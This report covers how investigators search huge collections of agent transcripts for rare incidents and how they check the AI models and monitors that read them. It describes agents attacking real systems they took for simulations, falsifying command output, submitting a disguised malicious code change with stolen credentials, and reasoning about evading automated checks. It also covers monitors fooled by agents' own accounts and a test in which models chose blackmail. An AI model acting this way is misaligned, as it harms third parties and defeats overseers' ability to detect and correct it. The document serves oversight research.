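Two stages in sequence, each with 90% recall, together find 81% of the bad runs. The second stage's recall has to be measured on the runs that the first stage passes on, because its recall on some other set may be misleading. For example, two readers might each find 80 of 100 bad runs when working alone. In sequence, they find 80 if both miss the same 20, but only 60 if they miss entirely different ones. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 gives 64, which is right only if the second reader does equally well on the bad runs that the first one flags and those it drops.

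### Why most flags are false

As the opening example showed, precision falls as bad runs become rarer. If p is the prevalence, r the recall, and a the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless runs that the filter flags), then

precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × a).

With a prevalence of 0.1%, 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 8% of flags are real (0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.08). The table shows 100,000 runs going through two stages, each with this recall and false-alarm rate.

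| | Bad runs | Harmless runs | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Flagged by both stages | 81 | 10 | 89% |

The last row is optimistic because the harmless runs that reach the second stage already looked suspicious to the first. If the second stage flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, people would receive about 100 false alarms along with the 81 real cases.

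Reducing false alarms improves precision more than raising recall does. Perfect recall in the first stage would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 15%. But for investigators trying to find every serious case, the ten runs the first stage missed matter more than having a model read a few hundred runs unnecessarily.

Anthropic's search was a far more extreme case. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one for every 1.3 million transcripts that the first stage flagged. Most of the flags probably identified internet access correctly, but internet access is often harmless. If the second stage had wrongly escalated even one in a thousand of the flagged transcripts, people would have had to check about 9,200.

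### What recent cascades have achieved

Some of the best results come from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in which a probe screened for misuse and a language model checked what the probe flagged. Together they achieved most of the performance of the language model alone, for little more than the cost of the probe. But investigators can use a probe only with access to the model's internal activity, and METR could not even run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

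Cascades that read text vary widely in cost. *CascadeFilter* (2026) describes a three-stage cascade that decides which records satisfy a condition written in ordinary language. Depending on the question, it sent between 2.5% and 31.2% of records to the most expensive stage. The average cost across 13 settings was about $0.0003 per record for each question. At that price, asking one question about 481 million records would cost about $143,000, though long transcripts would cost more. According to the paper, its totals may count some work twice.

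On one question, a small model alone was right 61% of the time. The cascade was right 95% of the time and sent about 30% of records to its last stage. But accuracy is a weak test when bad runs are rare, because if 0.1% of runs are bad, a filter that flags nothing is right 99.9% of the time. *CascadeFilter* does not guarantee any particular level of recall.

*Doomed from the Start* (2026) tests a cascade that stops failing agent runs early to save computing while aiming at a recall target. Across 24 configurations, its average recall stayed within 0.024 of the target, and at a 90% target it saved up to 60% of the computing. The savings almost disappeared when every stage was equally strict. Reviewers designing a two-stage search should likewise allow more misses at the stage where doing so saves the most.

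*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) describes a system that lets users set a target for accuracy, precision or recall, then chooses when to use a cheap model instead of an expensive one, called the "oracle". One example is a guarantee that the system's output will match the oracle's 90% of the time. Such a guarantee covers only the accuracy lost by using the cheap model. If the oracle fails to recognise a break-in, a system that matches it perfectly will miss the break-in too.

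### Re-finding known cases

The simplest way to measure recall is to check whether the search finds cases that investigators already know about. If its true recall is R, it will find all of k randomly chosen cases with probability Rᵏ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lowest recall that is reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/k).

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) analyses a rule from legal document review that uses ten known cases. If a search finds all ten, its recall is at least about 74%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic's search found four out of four, which gives a lower bound of only 47% at the same confidence level. Finding 59 out of 59 would be enough to show recall of at least 95%.

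The formula assumes that the known cases are a random selection of all real cases, but Anthropic's four all came from one partner's evaluations, and the company knew about them when it designed the search. It searched for signs of internet access because those cases had involved internet access. An undiscovered incident is likely to differ from the known ones in some way that helped it escape notice, so even the 47% bound may be too high. Counting the seven runs separately would raise the bound to 65%, but four of them were attempts at the same exercise and are closer to one test than to four.

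A known case can still reveal a specific weakness to fix. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitoring systems, which also has two stages, on the first three incidents. The system would probably have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, since it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the system flagged about 50%. Three incidents are too few to estimate overall recall well, since the 95% interval for catching two of three runs from 9% to 99%.

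### Planting test cases

Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic data when a category of behaviour is too rare to test a scanner on real examples. Reviewers can edit copies of ordinary transcripts to show the behaviour, mix them with the real records before the first stage runs, and keep a private list of the copies so they can be removed later.

Planted cases also show which stage misses bad runs. If reviewers plant 100 cases and the first stage flags 92, of which the second recognises 80, recall is 92% for the first stage, 87% for the second and 80% overall. The 95% interval for the overall figure is about 71% to 87%.

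This interval applies only to cases like the planted ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, propose a related stress test in which auditors generate variants of real cases by a stated method and measure how often the variants go undetected. Its guarantee covers only variants generated by that method. People are also likely to plant obvious cases, because they write them with the definition of the behaviour in mind.

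The most useful test cases therefore violate the filter's assumptions. For Anthropic's search, reviewers could alter copies of the four incident transcripts so that the agent reaches the outside system through an internal relay and no public address appears. If the first stage misses all of these, the reviewers have found a gap without waiting for an agent to exploit it.

### Reading what the filter passed over

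Known and planted cases can't reveal a kind of incident that nobody has thought of, so someone has to read unflagged records to find it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reading any number of flagged records cannot replace this. The flagged records would look the same even if every unflagged record were bad, so reading them can't rule that possibility out.

Lawyers call a random sample from the discarded documents an elusion sample. According to *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic-evidence specialists, elusion samples are joining or even replacing older ways of validating a legal search. Courts sometimes require one. In a dispute between the companies O2COOL and Deal Genius, a court ordered Deal Genius in January 2023 to sample the documents that its search terms did not match, according to a ruling reproduced on FindLaw.

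Elusion is the share of discarded records that are relevant. The scanner in the opening example left two bad runs among 960 unflagged ones, so its elusion was only 0.2%, even though it missed a fifth of the bad runs. Elusion was low partly because bad runs were rare. Only 1% of all runs were bad, so even a scanner that flagged nothing would have an elusion of 1%.

By the rule of three, if a sample of n unflagged records contains no bad ones, up to about 3/n of all unflagged records could still be bad. Anthropic's filter left about 472 million transcripts unflagged, so even a large sample with no bad records could not rule out many misses.

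| Unflagged transcripts read, all clean | Bad transcripts that could remain |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 471,000 |
| 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 300,000 | about 4,700 |
| 13.9 million | about 100 |

The sample alone can't rule out 471,000 unnoticed break-ins, though nobody has reason to believe they happened. If the search found all seven known runs and missed 471,000 others, its recall would be 0.0015%. A cleverer sampling plan would not help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any valid test able to rule out m missed cases when there are none requires reading a number of unflagged records roughly proportional to N₀/m, where N₀ is the total number of unflagged records. This holds even if the auditors have read every flagged record and choose each new record based on what they have already read.

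Reviewers can get a more useful bound by sampling a smaller, riskier pool. If a million of the unflagged transcripts came from cybersecurity evaluations, reading 3,000 of them and finding none bad would limit the misses in that pool to about 1,000. Reviewers should also sample the transcripts that the first stage flagged and the second dismissed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and advises also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged. If 3,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts that went to Anthropic's second stage were read and none were bad, the group could still contain about 9,200 bad ones, but that is far fewer than 471,000, and bad runs are more likely to be in this group.

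A strong model could read a larger sample than people can. At ten cents each, 300,000 readings would cost $30,000. It should be a different model from the one used in the second stage, which would probably overlook the same things again. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) notes that recall estimates are valid only with independent judgements of relevance, and that legal reviews seldom meet this condition. It proposes blind assessments, which for transcripts would mean mixing flagged and unflagged ones so that the reader cannot tell which is which.

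If reviewers find a missed case in the sample and improve the filter, they need a fresh sample to test the new version. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require auditors to finalize the filter before looking at the test results, because a filter adjusted to catch particular cases will perform better on those cases than on others. Reviewers who expect to rewrite their definitions several times should set aside enough unread records for a final test.

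### When the search can end

Legal reviewers have developed rules for stopping before they have read every document. In technology-assisted review, a model ranks documents by likely relevance, people read from the top, and their decisions retrain the model. Investigators working through a ranked list of flagged transcripts have much the same problem of deciding when to stop.

Some stopping rules use only what the review has already found. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes one that ends the review after a fixed number of batches, which makes the amount of reading predictable but ignores what reviewers may have missed. Another ends the review when recent batches contain few relevant documents. If 1% of a batch is relevant, reviewers must read about 100 documents to find the next relevant one, and at some point that is no longer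 worth the effort.

The knee method compares the early rate of finds with the recent rate. Reviewers can stop after at least 1,000 documents if the ratio of the early rate to the recent rate is high enough. The required ratio is six if they have found 150 or more relevant documents, but 152 if they have found only four. If all four were in the first 100 transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 3,800 more without a find before stopping. These methods assume that relevant documents become steadily rarer down the ranking. That is reasonable for a common behaviour with many similar cases, but an unusual break-in could be anywhere on the list, so a long stretch of harmless transcripts is weak evidence that there isn't a break-in further down.

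Lewis and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop searching, with a statistical guarantee. Before the search, reviewers read random records until they have a set number of relevant ones. They then run the search without revealing which records these are, and stop when it has found enough of them. The table shows how many the search must find for 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%.

| Hidden cases | Number the search must find | Random readings needed at 1% prevalence | At 0.1% prevalence |
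|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 30 | 28 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 15,800 | 158,000 |

Collecting more hidden cases can reduce the total work, because the search can stop before it finds the last one. In one test by Lewis and colleagues, the worst of 100 trials with 14 hidden cases took 14 times as much work as the worst with 30. The rule suits behaviours that turn up in a modest random sample. It couldn't have worked for the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July, which contained only six known bad ones.

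Many legal teams use a simpler test. They search until they think they have finished, read a random sample of the rest, and stop if it contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they use what they found to improve the search and try again. Lewis and colleagues explain that repeating the test makes it misleading, because each round is another chance to get a clean sample by luck. If 1% of the unflagged records are bad, a sample of 100 will be clean 37% of the time. If the search doesn't improve over five rounds, the chance of at least one clean sample is 90%. Reviewers can correct for this by setting the number of rounds beforehand and making each test stricter. For five rounds with a total error of 5%, each sample would need about 459 records instead of 299 to rule out an elusion of 1%.

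The overlap between two independent searches can also suggest how many cases remain. If one search finds 20 cases, another finds 30, and 15 are in both, the second found three-quarters of the first's cases. If it also found three-quarters of all cases, there are about 40 in total and five are still missing. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses an estimate of this kind to decide when to stop. The searches have to be independent, and two similar AI models will probably miss the same cases, which makes the estimated total too low. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its much larger second search found those three and a fourth. The formula gives a total of four, with none remaining, but the company already knew about all four when it ran the second search, so the searches may not have been independent.

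Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, ask whether the next document is worth the cost of reading it. One of their examples is a patent search, where finding a single earlier publication of the invention is enough to decide the question, much as finding a single break-in would be in a review of agent activity. Let b be the probability that an incident remains unfound, p the chance that the next transcript reveals it if it exists, and V the benefit of finding it instead of wrongly declaring that there was none. Reading the next transcript is worth b × p × V on average, and reviewers should stop when this falls below the cost. With b at 2%, p at one in 10,000 and V at $1 million, the reading is worth $2. That would justify a ten-cent reading by a model but not ten minutes of an investigator's time.

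Fletcher and Stevenson's own formula gives a lower value. It multiplies the chance of a find, b × p, by the value of perfect information, which is b × V when an incident is unlikely, and so counts b twice. Under this formula, the reading in this example would be worth four cents, and the model would stop as well. The gap grows as a search continues without success and b falls. Their rules still generally produced better results for the cost than recall targets did on the patent and medical collections they tested. But investigators looking for a rare and serious incident should use the higher value.

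Reviewers estimating prevalence can stop when further reading is unlikely to change a decision. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026), by the same researchers, applies this idea to medical evidence. Its methods greatly reduced the number of documents people had to read, and in most cases the conclusions agreed with those drawn from all the available evidence.

A search for serious incidents is harder to end because b depends on the recall of the search so far. Suppose investigators initially think there is an even chance that one more incident exists. If a search with 90% recall finds nothing, that probability falls to about 9%. If recall is only 47%, the most that re-finding four incidents can support, it falls to about 35%.

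## Checking the AI systems that read the transcripts

The recall of a search depends on the AI model that reads the transcripts and decides what happened in them. If the model misunderstands a transcript, the investigators usually repeat its mistake, because they never open most of the transcripts. At OpenAI, analysis agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the reading for METR and Redwood, and the team caught enough of the agents' mistakes to show what kinds to expect.

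### How METR's analysis agents went wrong

Some of the mistakes were ordinary data-handling errors. METR says that one analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early draft of a figure, and the team did not notice for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the team asked an agent to look through all the transcripts for anything interesting, it found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up.

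Other mistakes happened because the material was hard to follow. The first sweep for deception missed the falsified commands, and the later sweep for tampering still missed some in the transcript of the agent that had started the message board. METR thinks this was mostly because the falsification ran in background processes that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to track. The model that sorted messages by type of work also confused attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to tamper with logs, so the team merged the two categories in its graphs.

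Errors of judgement are more worrying because they can look like reasonable summaries. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The team had a second analysis agent review the case, and its assessment was even less accurate. It said the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent who submitted it knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

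This bias matters for one of the investigation's main findings, that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people. The finding rests largely on sweeps and summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model that reads transcripts charitably would tend to produce it whether or not it was true. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and their own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable at that point. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if their monitoring did not have the same bias.

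The investigators found the agents' work hard to check by hand, because a message or a line of reasoning meant little without context and the reports often failed to highlight the most important findings. Meridian Labs' Inspect Scout makes part of this easier by numbering the messages in a transcript, so that a model's explanation can cite them and a person can go straight to the passage. Citations help a person check that something happened, but they don't show what a summary leaves out. To catch an omission, someone has to read passages that the agent did not select, or compare totals. For example, counting how many transcripts had contributed to the draft figure might have revealed the missing data in minutes.

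GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have. It also worried that reading about so much cooperation between agents might make the model more inclined to collude with them. The summaries could also have been favourable simply because much of what the model read was agents justifying their own actions. Investigators could test for both problems by having another developer's model repeat a sample of the readings, although a company may not want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

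Better instructions reduced the errors somewhat, but METR believes a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them.

### Monitors that believe the agent

A similar weakness explains why Anthropic's two-stage monitor, described in the previous section, would probably have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident. This offline monitor reads transcripts after the event, using Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions followed by a second filter. Mythos 5's reasoning contained repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated these as true and the activity as permitted. It flagged far more of the actions once the researchers removed the reasoning.

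Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in any of the incidents. An agent can therefore mislead a monitor without intending to, by recording a mistaken or self-serving account of what it is doing.

The company's results for the first three incidents show that removing the reasoning from every transcript would create a different problem. The last column gives results for a separate classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product.

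| Model in the incident | Offline monitor, with reasoning | Offline monitor, without reasoning | Actions the coding product's classifier would have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 1% of actions flagged | about 50% flagged | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 50% of actions during the attack flagged | not reported | 55% |
| Internal research model | incident flagged | nothing flagged | 7% |

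The monitor would have caught the internal model mainly because that model eventually wrote about the harm it had done. Its actions alone looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise. Reviewers should therefore have a model read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and follow up on a flag from either reading. This costs less than twice as much as reading only the full transcript, because the version without reasoning is shorter, but it will produce more false alarms.

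A monitor that flags more activity is not necessarily better. Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks flagged more than 40% of the turns in all three incidents. But they are designed to block offensive hacking, and all of these evaluations were hacking exercises. The classifiers would have flagged the harmless runs too, so they could not have distinguished the three incidents from them.

People can make the same mistake as the monitor. In July, Anthropic said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had said. The company also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding text. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had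 been during the run. Reviewers who doubt an agent's account can likewise give a model the evidence without the account.

### How well models find faults in agent records

Several benchmarks measure this ability, starting with two from 2025. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step that decided it. Models then tried to identify both by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving the search. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

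The other benchmark covers every error in a record. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four experts in software engineering and debugging labelled 148 records of agents answering research questions or fixing software. They found 841 errors and noted the type and location of each. Labelling took 30 to 40 minutes a record. The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the type and the location right for only 11% of errors overall. Scores tended to fall as records got longer, and the longest records were too long for three of the models to process.

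Newer models did not do much better when they read the transcripts in the same way. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three 2026 models. It also tested the researchers' own system, which uses GPT-5.4 to judge each step separately and then looks for patterns across the run. The table gives the share of reported errors that matched a labelled error in both type and location.

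| Reader | Research questions | Software fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), whole record | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole record | 10.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole record | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, whole record | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, separate steps | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The same model scored at least four times as high when it read one step at a time. However, the researchers work for Deepchecks and were testing the company's own product, with an additional model translating the product's findings into TRAIL's categories. The score measures only precision, so a reader could get a perfect score by reporting one obvious error and missing all the others. On a measure that penalizes missed errors but ignores location, the gain was much smaller, from 0.43 to 0.55 on research questions and from 0.50 to 0.70 on software fixes.

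Judging single steps also misses problems that only appear across a run. In an example from Madvil and colleagues, an agent had to find figures in a YouTube video and made them up instead. Step-by-step review and whole-run review both found the invented figures. Only the step-by-step review found a badly formatted command, and only the whole-run review found the poor search and the repeated useless calls. A falsified command could be just as hard to spot from one step, because the agent might have set up the falsification much earlier.

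*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that including the agents' inputs and surroundings in the record, instead of only their outputs, improved fault identification by up to 76.5% on another benchmark, TraceElephant. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, also gives scores that allow an answer to be a few steps off.

That allowance is sensible because the labels are open to dispute. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that choosing the decisive step can require a lot of expertise and that the labels are often ambiguous. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies arguing that there is often no single correct step. It also warns that the position of the labelled step can distort scores, because if that step usually comes early, a method that always guesses an early step will score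 well without reading the transcript. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on guessing by position.

Researchers can get around this problem by creating faults whose location is certain. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Researchers made them by inserting an error into each of a number of successful runs and keeping only the runs that failed as a result. These labels are much more certain, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

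None of these scores is a good estimate of how often a sweep for break-ins will fail. Nearly 42% of the errors in TRAIL were formatting mistakes or departures from instructions, and deciding whether a run contains an attack is easier than naming the exact step where a plan went wrong. The models in the table are also older than the one METR used. The benchmarks do show that the way a model reads transcripts can matter more than the choice of model, and that investigators need to measure errors on their own records.

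### Correcting a count for known errors

Once investigators know how often their reader is wrong, they can correct its count. Let q be the share of runs that the reader flags, r its recall, and a its false-alarm rate. If the true prevalence is p, the flags consist of real cases it catches and harmless runs it gets wrong:

q = p × r + (1 − p) × a.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − a) ÷ (r − a).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct surveys that rely on imperfect medical tests. METR found falsified commands in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7.4%. It did not measure its reader's error rates, but if the recall was 80% and the false-alarm rate 1%, the corrected prevalence would be (0.074 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or about 8.1%, which is about 105 transcripts. The missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out in this example, but they may not at other error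 rates.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 9.3% |
| 80% | 1% | 8.1% |
| 80% | 5% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 13.1% |
| 80% | 10% | −3.7% |

A negative result means that the assumed rates don't fit the data, because a reader with a 10% false-alarm rate should have flagged at least 10% of the runs.

Because nearly all runs are harmless, the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the corrected prevalence. Investigators therefore need to measure it precisely, which takes more labels than they might expect. If people read 100 harmless runs and the model flagged one of them, the estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% interval extends from almost zero to 5.4%. Across that interval, with recall fixed at 80%, the corrected prevalence ranges from 2.6% to 9.2%.

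This correction gives the same result as the one in the opening example, which multiplied the number of flagged runs by precision and divided by recall. Unlike precision, recall and the false-alarm rate don't automatically change with prevalence, so investigators can measure them on one set of runs, perhaps one with extra bad runs added, and apply them to another. This works only if the reader performs equally well on both sets. Anthropic's monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack and 1% of Mythos 5's, so a recall measured on one model's transcripts could be badly wrong for another's.

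### Adding human labels to the machine's count

A second method avoids borrowing error rates from elsewhere. It is the simplest version of the correction for a cheap reader described earlier, with people labelling a random subset in which every run was equally likely to be included:

estimate = model's average over all runs + average of (human label − model's label) over the labelled runs.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

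Suppose the model flags 96 of 1,300 runs and people label a random 200, with these results:

| | People say bad | People say harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Model did not flag | 4 | 181 | 185 |
| Total | 17 | 183 | 200 |

The human and the model each label a run 1 for bad or 0 for harmless. Subtracting the model's label from the human's gives +1 for the four bad runs the model missed, −1 for its two false alarms, and 0 for the other 194 runs. The average difference is 2 ÷ 200, or one percentage point, so the estimate is 7.4% + 1% = 8.4%.

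Using only the human labels would give 17 ÷ 200, or 8.5%, which is almost the same figure but much less certain. The 95% interval is 4.9% to 12.1% with human labels alone and 6.2% to 10.6% with the model's verdicts added. Without the verdicts, people would have to label about 420 runs instead of 200 to get the narrower interval. At 35 minutes a run, the typical labelling time in TRAIL, using the verdicts would save about 125 hours.

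The method needs fewer human labels because the model and the people usually agree. If they often disagreed, the differences would vary more and the interval would widen. The estimate would still be right on average, even with a biased model, provided the human labels are correct and people chose the labelled runs at random. Passages that an analysis agent recommended are not a random sample, so they can't be used for this.

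### When the correction fails

In this arithmetic, the human label counts as the truth. Suppose the people in the example had accepted the model's verdict on the four runs it missed. They would have recorded only the two false alarms, and the average difference would have been minus one percentage point. The estimate would have fallen to 6.4%, further from the truth than the uncorrected 7.4%. Hiding the model's verdict from people stops them from copying it, though they still make mistakes of their own.

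Long transcripts make this kind of mistake likely. Someone may need to read only a few pages to confirm that a flagged command is false, but they need to read the whole run to confirm that it contains no false commands. That could take 250 hours for a run of five million tokens, and labelling 200 such runs properly would take 50,000 hours. In practice, people would ask an AI model which passages to read, and would miss any false commands outside those passages.

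Investigators could label short segments instead, but might find too few positive cases. A segment of 20,000 tokens takes about an hour to read. If 1,300 runs average five million tokens each, they contain 325,000 segments. Suppose 96 of those runs each have three segments with falsified commands. A random sample of 200 segments would have about an 84% chance of containing none of them. Investigators could sample more heavily from segments with unusual output, but would still need some random segments from the rest.

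The problem is worse for rarer behaviours. METR's sweep for agents that considered alerting a human found between three and six real cases. If there were no others, a random sample of 200 transcripts would have had a 37% to 61% chance of including none. A sample with no real cases can be used to measure false alarms but not recall. Even the 17 bad runs in the worked example are too few to estimate recall precisely. The model caught 13 of them, a recall of 76%, but the 95% interval runs from 50% to 93%.

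With few cases, the usual formula can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. If people had agreed with the model on all 200 runs, every difference would have been zero, and so would the formula's margin of error. By the rule of three, the model could still have been wrong on up to 1.5% of runs, or about 20 of the 1,300.

Having several AI models label the runs does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *CatchBench* compared judges on 126 cases and found that a leading AI model scored highest at locating faults, but it was one of eight judges with close scores. Choosing among those eight by score is partly luck, and similar scores do not show whether two judges fail on the same cases. When METR asked for a second opinion on the malicious code change, both analysis agents understated the deception. If the team had treated their agreement as confirmation, it would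 have been more confident in a wrong conclusion. People can share a model's errors too, as when Anthropic's researchers and its monitor both relied on Mythos 5's account of a simulation.

To detect shared errors, investigators need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the agent's account. Network logs and the victim's records can show that a connection was real, whatever the agent wrote about it. Planted cases have a known answer because the investigators wrote them. Some falsehoods are simple enough for a program to check. One of the falsified commands that METR found should have printed the word "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" instead. A program that works out what simple commands ought to print could flag every such mismatch without interpreting the agent's behaviour. It would miss falsified results that looked plausible, so its count would only be a minimum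 and investigators would still need the estimate.

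## Running experiments to learn why an agent acted

Investigators can use a program to confirm that a command printed the wrong word, or a network log to confirm that an agent reached a real server. But to learn why the agent did it, they have to reread a few transcripts, think of rival explanations, and rerun the model under altered conditions to see which explanation the results support.

Experiments to learn why an agent acted need a separate budget from the search for incidents. The cost of a search grows with the number of records, while the cost of an explanation grows with the number of possible causes investigators test, and is about the same whether the incident turned up among a thousand runs or a hundred million. If both share one budget, the search will tend to use it up, since it comes first and there are usually more records to scan. Investigators also have to choose which incidents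 to explain, because few organisations could run experiments on all the incidents already on record. According to The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 in which agents built by leading companies defied what their users wanted, escaped from a test or falsified results.

Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to look. It published a full analysis of them nearly seven weeks later, and by then it had changed its mind about the cause.

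### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. The company said Claude had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones because its prompts stated that it had no internet access. The newest of the three models had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, while the oldest had carried on. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents could not establish a trend, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

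In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic blamed the models as well as the misconfiguration. It described the models' faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish the task even when this could do harm. Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. The internal research model tested whether the internet was real, but misread the results in a way that let it continue. Opus 4.7 knew that the company it was attacking was real but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise.

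Reruns also weakened the reassuring observation that the newest model had backed off. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had backed off and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. The original transcript alone could not show how unusual the decision to stop was.

### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic's main method was to read what the models had written before each action. In its reasoning during the Mythos 5 run, the model described new evidence as part of a simulation 72% of the time, didn't address whether it was real 27% of the time, and clearly called it real in only three places, about 1%. In five places, the model noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or not. None of those five came when it was about to do harm, so they are weak evidence that it didn't care whether the harm was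 real.

Written reasoning can omit the real cause of a decision. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model answered "no" to a moral question when the prompt included a user's opinion and "yes" when it didn't, but its reasoning never mentioned the opinion. A stated reason can also have little effect on the decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied models that resorted to blackmail in a test scenario and sometimes wrote about preserving themselves. When the researchers removed those sentences and had the models continue, the theme usually disappeared within one to four attempts, but this made almost no difference to how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which a model formed a plan had more effect. Someone who read only the transcripts could easily have concluded that self-preservation was the motive.

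Investigators can also question the model by cutting the transcript off at some point, inserting a message from a person, and recording the answer. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing a malicious package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. About 180 actions later, the figure had fallen to roughly 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package. It rose to about 40% after the software condensed the earlier part of the run into a summary to save space. Nothing in the outside world had changed at that moment, which suggests that the accumulated text was shaping the answers.

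The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers that it was told operators would not read. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had permission to attack the real company. When Anthropic then asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. The follow-up was leading, so the concession doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 knew this all along.

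A model's predictions of its own behavior can also be unreliable. Anthropic asked the internal model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 cases but continued the task anyway in 210 of those, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

Anthropic says it trusts reading and follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. They also take the least effort, but both rely on the model's account of itself, and relying on that account led to Anthropic's mistake in July. These methods are better for producing explanations than for choosing between them.

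### Changing what the model sees

Investigators can test for bias by taking evidence out of its context. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, compared with about 1% in the original reasoning. For the internal model, which had spent much longer on the question, the figures were 66% out of context and 31% in the original reasoning.

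The comparison has two flaws. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model often didn't address the matter. More importantly, the original had read a prompt saying that it had no internet access, while the copies saw only the outputs. Even an unbiased reader would discount signs of a real network after reading that prompt. A fairer test would keep the prompt and remove only the model's own earlier reasoning and actions. The gap would probably shrink, but the prompt probably wouldn't explain all of it.

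Resampling is a more direct test of what caused an action. Investigators restart the model from a point in the recorded run, often after editing the text, and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this at the point where Opus 4.7 had found the real company.

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added a registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
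| Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

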